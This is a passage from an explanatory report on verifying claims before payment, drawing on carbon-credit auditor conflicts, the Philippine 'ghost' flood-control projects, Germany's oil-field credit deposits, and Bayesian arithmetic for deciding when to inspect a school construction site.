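Responding to Renoster's proposals in 2024, Verra said random assignment would be "complicated" and could double the cost of an audit if the auditor came from another region, according to Mongabay. Verra also says auditors must negotiate fees case by case because projects differ so much. Gujarat's flat fee worked for similar visits within one state, but a forest project in Zimbabwe needs a different budget from a stove project in Malawi. A registry could still choose at random from the firms qualified in each region and set the fee by type and size of project. The pool would often be small. In a recent year of the UN's older carbon scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, ten firms did about 99% of verifications.

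The working group behind ICVCM's July 2026 report on oversight of carbon-credit auditors (VVBs) included Verra, Gold Standard, several audit firms and the auditors' own association. It recommended that programmes ban VVBs from consulting for clients they audit, limit consecutive audits by the same firm or person, and have developers pay much of the fee before the result is known. It also recommended that auditors declare that no part of their pay depends on a positive opinion. The group discussed having programmes pay VVBs directly but did not recommend it, and noted that changing the payer does not by itself remove conflicts of interest. A registry that earns fees on credits also has a reason to favour generous audits. ICVCM attributes the recommendations to the participants, not all of whom agreed with every one.

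In Gujarat's old system, 29% of audits reported false compliance despite rotation limits and the threat of losing a licence. Rotation and declarations alone may therefore change little. The working group's call for oversight to include site visits and checks on real conditions is more promising. It also recommends witness audits, in which an overseer watches the auditor at work, but an unannounced second visit after the auditor has left is a better test, because an auditor will be careful while being watched.

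### The Philippines: from 421 ghosts to 14

Even an independent inspector can be wrong. In October 2025 the Philippine government announced that the armed forces, the defence department and the economic planning department had checked about 8,000 public works and confirmed 421 of them, or 5%, as "ghost" projects that didn't exist (Sinaking, *DPWH flags 421 ‘ghost’ projects in nationwide audit*). In January 2026 the acting justice secretary told senators that his department was convinced about only 14 of the 421. By then prosecutors had filed cases over two of the 14 and were still investigating the rest (SunStar, *DOJ*, 2026).

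Wrong coordinates explain part of the gap. The Manila Times' *DOJ says only 14 of 421 alleged flood control 'ghost projects' confirmed* (2026) quotes a justice department spokesman who said that some of the supposed ghost projects existed, but away from their recorded locations. An error of one in the second decimal place of a latitude moves a site by about 1.1 kilometres. Soldiers sent to the wrong point could truthfully report an empty riverbank when the flood wall was a kilometre away.

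The public works secretary, Vince Dizon, had already said in September 2025 that the coordinates on the president's public website usually led him to the wrong place, according to *Sumbong sa Pangulo website's flood control locations false, manipulated*. He suspected that staff had learned to cheat the system that produced the coordinates. Senator Panfilo Lacson later accused Dizon's predecessor, Manuel Bonoan, of deliberately supplying false coordinates. Bonoan said that he had relied on data from his employees, according to GMA News' *Vince Dizon*. Dizon said the authorities were still checking whether the errors were deliberate.

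The two numbers also measure different things. The 421 are projects that inspectors did not find, while the 14 are those for which the justice department had gathered enough evidence to be convinced. It did not clear the other 407. About half of the flagged projects had been rechecked by mid-January, and Dizon expected the number of ghosts to rise as his department looked at older contracts. The 14 is therefore a minimum. The government had announced the 421 as a finding before the list was finished.

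Even a small error rate can fill a list of ghost projects mostly with real ones. Suppose 80 of 8,000 projects were ghosts and inspectors found them all, but bad coordinates led them to report 4% of the real projects as missing. Their list would contain 80 ghosts and 317 real projects, so only about one in five of the listed projects would be a ghost. An inspector who finds nothing should therefore record "not found at these coordinates", then ask the responsible engineer to show them the project. If the engineer takes them to a structure somewhere else, the inspector has to check that nobody has already claimed it for another contract.

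### Davao Occidental: a wall of disputed age

Finding a structure on site does not prove that a project was finished as recorded either. The government paid 96.5 million pesos for one of the disputed projects, a flood wall along the Culaman River in Davao Occidental province, and recorded it as complete in 2022. On 25 September 2025, Dizon and an adviser to the infrastructure commission visited the site. Residents told them that work had started three weeks earlier, according to *P96.5-M ‘ghost project’ discovered in Davao Occidental* (2025). The adviser declared the area a crime scene and stopped the work.

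Unnamed insiders then gave the Daily Tribune drone footage of a concrete wall at the site, and said that the contractor had repaired it after floods in November 2022. When the trial of ten people opened in April 2026, a government quality inspector testified that an incomplete structure stood there in October 2025, and that its coordinates did not match the plans. A defence lawyer argued that a project that physically exists can't be a ghost project, and that the only question was a 400-metre difference in the starting point (SunStar's *‘Not a ghost project’* (2026)).

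The judge, Nelson Leyco, considered the date of construction more important. SunStar's *Discaya ok'd to post bail* (2026) reports that his July 2026 bail ruling found strong evidence that nobody had built the wall in 2022. Investigators had seen fresh-looking concrete and no remains of an older wall. The drawing that should have recorded the finished work was almost identical to the original design, despite the supposed change of location. Leyco also reasoned that a wall built to its certified specifications would have survived the floods. The defence could answer that point more easily than the absence of remains, because a badly built wall could have washed away, which would be a different fraud.

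Leyco's ruling, which doesn't decide anyone's guilt, granted bail to the contractor Sarah Discaya and one official because the evidence of their own involvement was too weak, and refused it to the construction company's president and seven officials.

A visit in 2025 can show what stands on the riverbank, but archived satellite images from 2022 to 2024 would be better evidence of when it appeared. The plans called for two kilometres of wall, which would probably show as a pale line even in free images. A reviewer could also have questioned the payment from the office, because the work was recorded as 50% complete after four days, equivalent to about 250 metres of finished wall a day.

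## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to pay

The contractor building the rural school has claimed $28,000 for finished walls. The file contains twenty photographs, an invoice for blocks and a progress report. The engineer can also fetch a satellite image from an archive, phone the head teacher or drive to the site unannounced. Each check costs money and delays the payment, so the engineer needs to know how much it would add to the evidence in the file.

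### Twenty photographs from one contractor

An engineer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence if the pieces are independent, which here means that a contractor who successfully fakes one is no more likely to succeed with the next.

Suppose again that 10% of claims are false, and that 95% of honest contractors and 80% of dishonest ones can send a convincing photograph. Each photograph has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19. Multiplying the ratios for all 22 items gives about 44, which would cut the chance of a false claim to about 0.25%.

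That figure is far too low, because a contractor who can generate one convincing photograph can generate the other nineteen, the invoice and the report in the same afternoon. The correct rule for two items, A and B, is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among claims where A already looked convincing

Suppose that after a convincing first photograph, 99% of honest contractors and 98% of dishonest ones also get each further item right. Each further item then has a likelihood ratio of 1.01, and all 22 items, including the photograph, have a combined ratio of about 1.5. This lowers the chance of a false claim to about 7%, compared with 8.6% after the photograph alone.

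Extra photographs can still help when the evidence is insufficient, since pictures of every side leave fewer places to hide an unfinished wall. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (Boonstra, Meester and Slooten, 2024) shows that any new piece of information allows better decisions. But the improvement may be too small to justify the cost of collecting the information.

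Forensic scientists also have difficulty combining related evidence. *Combining multiple pieces of evidence using a lower bound for the LR* (2018) warns that an expert who reports a separate likelihood ratio for each item loses the information about how the items depend on one another, and leaves the decision maker to combine the ratios. A ministry would have this problem if it bought software that scored each photograph separately. University of Dundee's *Combining evidence* recommends mapping the logical links between items before calculating anything. For the school, the engineer can sort the file by who could have made each item, and count everything from one person as roughly one item.

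### The school, step by step

The engineer chooses the other three sources, so the contractor can't generate them. The rates and costs below are assumptions, and each row covers the case where the check supported the claim.

| Step | Supports a true claim | Supports a false claim | Chance the claim is false, if sources are independent | Chance, allowing for overlap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
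| Before any check | | | 10% | 10% | |
| Contractor's files, counted as one item | 95% | 80% | 8.6% | 8.6% | $20 |
| Satellite image from the archive | 90% | 30% | 3.0% | 3.0% | $50 |
| Call to the head teacher | 95% | 20% | 0.65% | 1.6% | $5 |
| Unannounced visit | 98% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.03% | $600 |

The satellite check and the call to the teacher overlap because one trick can defeat both. A wall of loose blocks casts the same shadow as a finished wall, and the teacher may believe it is finished. The table therefore assumes that when a false claim has passed the satellite check, the teacher supports it 50% of the time instead of 20%, which lowers the call's ratio from 4.75 to 1.9. The trick is less likely to fool the engineer, who can push the wall during the visit.

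None of these checks covers the steel in the corners unless the engineer drills during the visit.

### Five choices

| What the engineer has learned | Chance the claim is false | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's files look right | 8.6% | Ask for more |
| The image and the teacher also support the claim | 1.6% | Pay |
| The image shows no walls, and nobody can reach the teacher | 40% | Inspect |
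| The image shows no walls, and the teacher says there are none | 92% | Inspect, and refuse if the visit confirms it |

Asking for more evidence helps mainly when it comes from a different source. After twenty photographs from one source, another would change very little, while a $5 call to someone else could change the decision.

Partial payment makes sense when the evidence supports some parts of a claim better than others, as when the automated review confirmed only 80% of the walls. It lets the contractor pay the crew while the two sides argue about the back wall.

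A $600 site visit is worthwhile even when a claim is 92% likely to be false. About one in thirteen contractors making such claims is honest, and refusing them all would cost the honest ones $2,100 per claim, averaged over all the claims refused.

A claimant may also refuse the visit. Dirk Messner, president of the German Environment Agency, called refusals by emission projects "a very strong indication" that the owners would not meet their obligations, according to Offshore Technology's *Germany blocks oil carbon credits over Chinese fraud concerns*. If the contract makes access a condition of payment, the payer can withhold the money without proving what a refusal means.

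### How the sum changes the decision

A visit pays for itself if it prevents a larger average loss than it costs:

chance the claim is false × sum at stake × share of false claims a visit catches > cost of the visit

With a $600 visit that catches 98% of false claims, the thresholds are:

| Sum at stake | Visit pays for itself if the chance is above | After the contractor's files alone (8.6%) | After the image and call as well (1.6%) |
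|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 61% | No visit | No visit |
| $5,000 | 12% | No visit | No visit |
| $28,000 | 2.2% | Visit | No visit |
| $500,000 | 0.12% | Visit | Visit |

For the school, the image and the call cost $55 and usually save a $600 trip. For larger sums, the overlap between the two matters. An engineer who treated them as independent would think a visit worthwhile only for sums above about $94,000. Allowing for the overlap lowers that threshold to about $38,000.

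The ministry should apply the threshold to the whole contract, since a contractor could otherwise split a large claim into small invoices. It should also use some of its random visits to check small claims.

The formula includes only the payment. If a school wall without steel falls on a class, the harm far exceeds $28,000, so the engineer should inspect the steel before the crew covers it, whatever the formula's result.

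### Payment terms that need less proof

A payer can also limit its losses by changing when it pays, most simply by holding back a share of each payment until the building is finished and has shown no serious defects for some months. A ministry that holds back 10% of $100,000 of earlier work has $10,000 it can keep after a proven fraud, if the contract lets it. A contractor who overclaims $2,800 for the back wall then loses money on average if the chance of getting caught is above 22%. For a contractor who invents the whole $28,000, the chance would have to be above 74%, so the retained sum mostly deters small frauds.

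The ministry could also tie payment to a later outcome that is easier to check, such as by holding half the wall payment until pupils have used the classroom through a rainy season. A wall of loose blocks would probably not last that long. But an honest contractor who borrows the withheld $14,000 at 2% a month for six months pays $1,680 in interest, and one who can't borrow may not bid at all. The school might also stay empty because nobody hired a teacher, which isn't the contractor's fault.

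Carbon registries can ask for replacement credits, because one valid tonne can replace another. Verra has asked the Guizhou tree-planting developer for them. This works only if the developer has money and the registry can make it pay. A deposit avoids that problem, because the payer has a claim on the money before anything goes wrong.

### Germany's deposit

Germany's scheme for emission cuts at oil fields required developers to provide a bank guarantee before they could issue credits, according to the German Environment Agency's *Projects in the fuel sector (UERV)*. Investigators later suspected that many of the scheme's Chinese projects were fake.

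The agency based the deposit partly on the expected market value of the credits. Until December 2023 it used the value that developers stated in their own documents, with a minimum of €15 a tonne. In January 2024 it raised the minimum to €100. The government's answer to parliament, *Mutmaßlicher Betrug bei Fake-Klimaprojekten in China* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024), attributes the change to market research that the agency began before it received the first fraud allegation.

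The old minimum deposit of €15 a tonne was far below the market price of the credits, which Insurance Journal (2024) reported at about €85 a tonne, down from a peak of €440 in 2022. Suppose a developer has to replace 100,000 false credits at €85 each, for €8.5 million. With a deposit of €15 a tonne, it can walk away and lose only €1.5 million. With the new minimum of €100, it would lose €10 million, so replacing the credits is cheaper. At the 2022 peak, replacement would have cost €44 million, and even the new minimum would have been too low. The government says most developers named values well above €15, so real deposits were probably larger than in this example.

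If the agency finds that a developer has issued false credits, it proceeds in this order:

1. It deletes the credits if they are still in the developer's account.
2. If they are gone, it orders the developer to supply valid ones and blocks the account until it does.
3. If the developer misses the deadline, the deposit goes to the treasury.

By 1 November 2024 the agency had not collected any deposits. The government said no review had yet met the legal conditions. Deleting credits was also of limited use, because fuel companies had already used 6.6 million of the 6.9 million credits issued since 2020. To cancel a used credit, the authorities would normally have to prove that the fuel company knew the credit was unlawful or was grossly negligent.

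Germany has since revoked the credits of 30 of the 45 suspicious projects, which had claimed 2.1 million tonnes, according to *ExxonMobil Hit as Germany Revokes 2.1 Million Carbon Credits From Chinese Projects*. Only six of the revocations are known to be final. The article doesn't mention any money recovered from deposits. It says buyers may have to pay for replacement credits, although the government's 2024 answer suggests that buyers who acted in good faith would usually be safe.

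The deposit also expired too soon. The agency allowed developers to issue credits after a quick check and had until a year after the crediting period ended to do a full review. It then released the deposit if it had found nothing wrong. The Bundestag research service's *Rechtsfolgen unrichtiger Upstream-Emissionsminderungsnachweise* (2024) points out that the agency then loses an important means of making a developer replace false credits. If a project's crediting period ended in December 2021, its deposit had expired by the end of 2022, eight months before the first tip arrived. Messner told DW that three employees handled these projects. A deposit has to last as long as fraud usually takes to discover, and somebody has to do the review before it expires.

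### Honest claimants

Every check also delays or prevents payment to some people who told the truth. If the ministry holds the $28,000 for a month, a contractor with twelve masons at $10 a day has to find about $3,000 for wages. A long delay after certification can also breach the contract, so the ministry has to finish its checks before the engineer certifies the payment.

People with cheap phones or weak signals are more likely to send blurred pictures and miss video calls. When a claim has these problems, the engineer should send it to another check, such as the call to the teacher, and not mark it down.

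The law firm Debevoise similarly advises insurers, in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), not to "overcorrect" by slowing down or wrongly denying genuine claims. It considers a customer who uses AI to exaggerate real damage. Many policies allow the insurer to reject the whole claim if the customer lied deliberately. But the insurer may fail to prove this, and the customer can accuse it of acting in bad faith. Regulators may also object if its checks lead to false accusations against honest people. Insurers therefore often pay the undisputed part and reject the rest when the proof of fraud is not definitive, but they may deny the whole claim when the signs of fraud are strong.

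A payer who refuses a claim should name the fact in doubt, such as whether the walls were standing on 12 May, so that the claimant can respond. The payer does not have to reveal which check raised the doubt.

Appeals matter most for small claims, because a $600 visit before every refusal of a $1,000 payment would cost too much. Someone who did not make the first decision should hear the appeal, and the claimant should be able to ask for a visit. The scheme could charge the claimant for the visit only if the claim turns out to be false.

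The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of wrongful refusals. If a ministry wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 honest claims and only a quarter of those 20 claimants appeal, the ministry will learn of only five of its mistakes. Checking a random sample of refused claims in person would give a better estimate.

### A checklist for the verifier

The checks are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A verifier can stop when the next check would cost more than the loss it is likely to prevent, but should always do the last two before refusing to pay.

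| Check | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Write down what must be true before you pay, and which parts no picture can show | Insufficient |
| Take the location from the contract or an official map, not from the claim | Misplaced |
| Search past claims for the same picture, invoice or coordinates | Misplaced |
| Sort the file by who could have made each item, and count each person's items as one | Fabricated |
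| Collect original files, and check any signature, its time window and whether the certificate is still valid | Fabricated |
| Confirm invoices and certificates with the issuer, using contact details from an official register | Fabricated |
| Ask on the day for a view you choose, with wide and close shots and an object for scale | Staged or misplaced |
| Phone someone who uses the building or should have received the aid, using a number the claimant didn't supply | Staged or fabricated |
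| Download the satellite image from the operator, and compare it with earlier ones | Fabricated or misplaced |
| Test the baseline against data the developer didn't choose | Insufficient |
| Inspect hidden work before the crew covers it, or drill afterwards | Insufficient |
| Visit without notice, including some sites chosen at random | Staged |
| Hold back part of the payment, or take a deposit that lasts until fraud would normally come to light | Any that the other checks missed |
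| Tell the claimant which fact is in doubt, and invite an answer | A false alarm for any of the four |
| Let a different person decide the appeal, with a visit if the claimant asks for one | A false alarm for any of the four |
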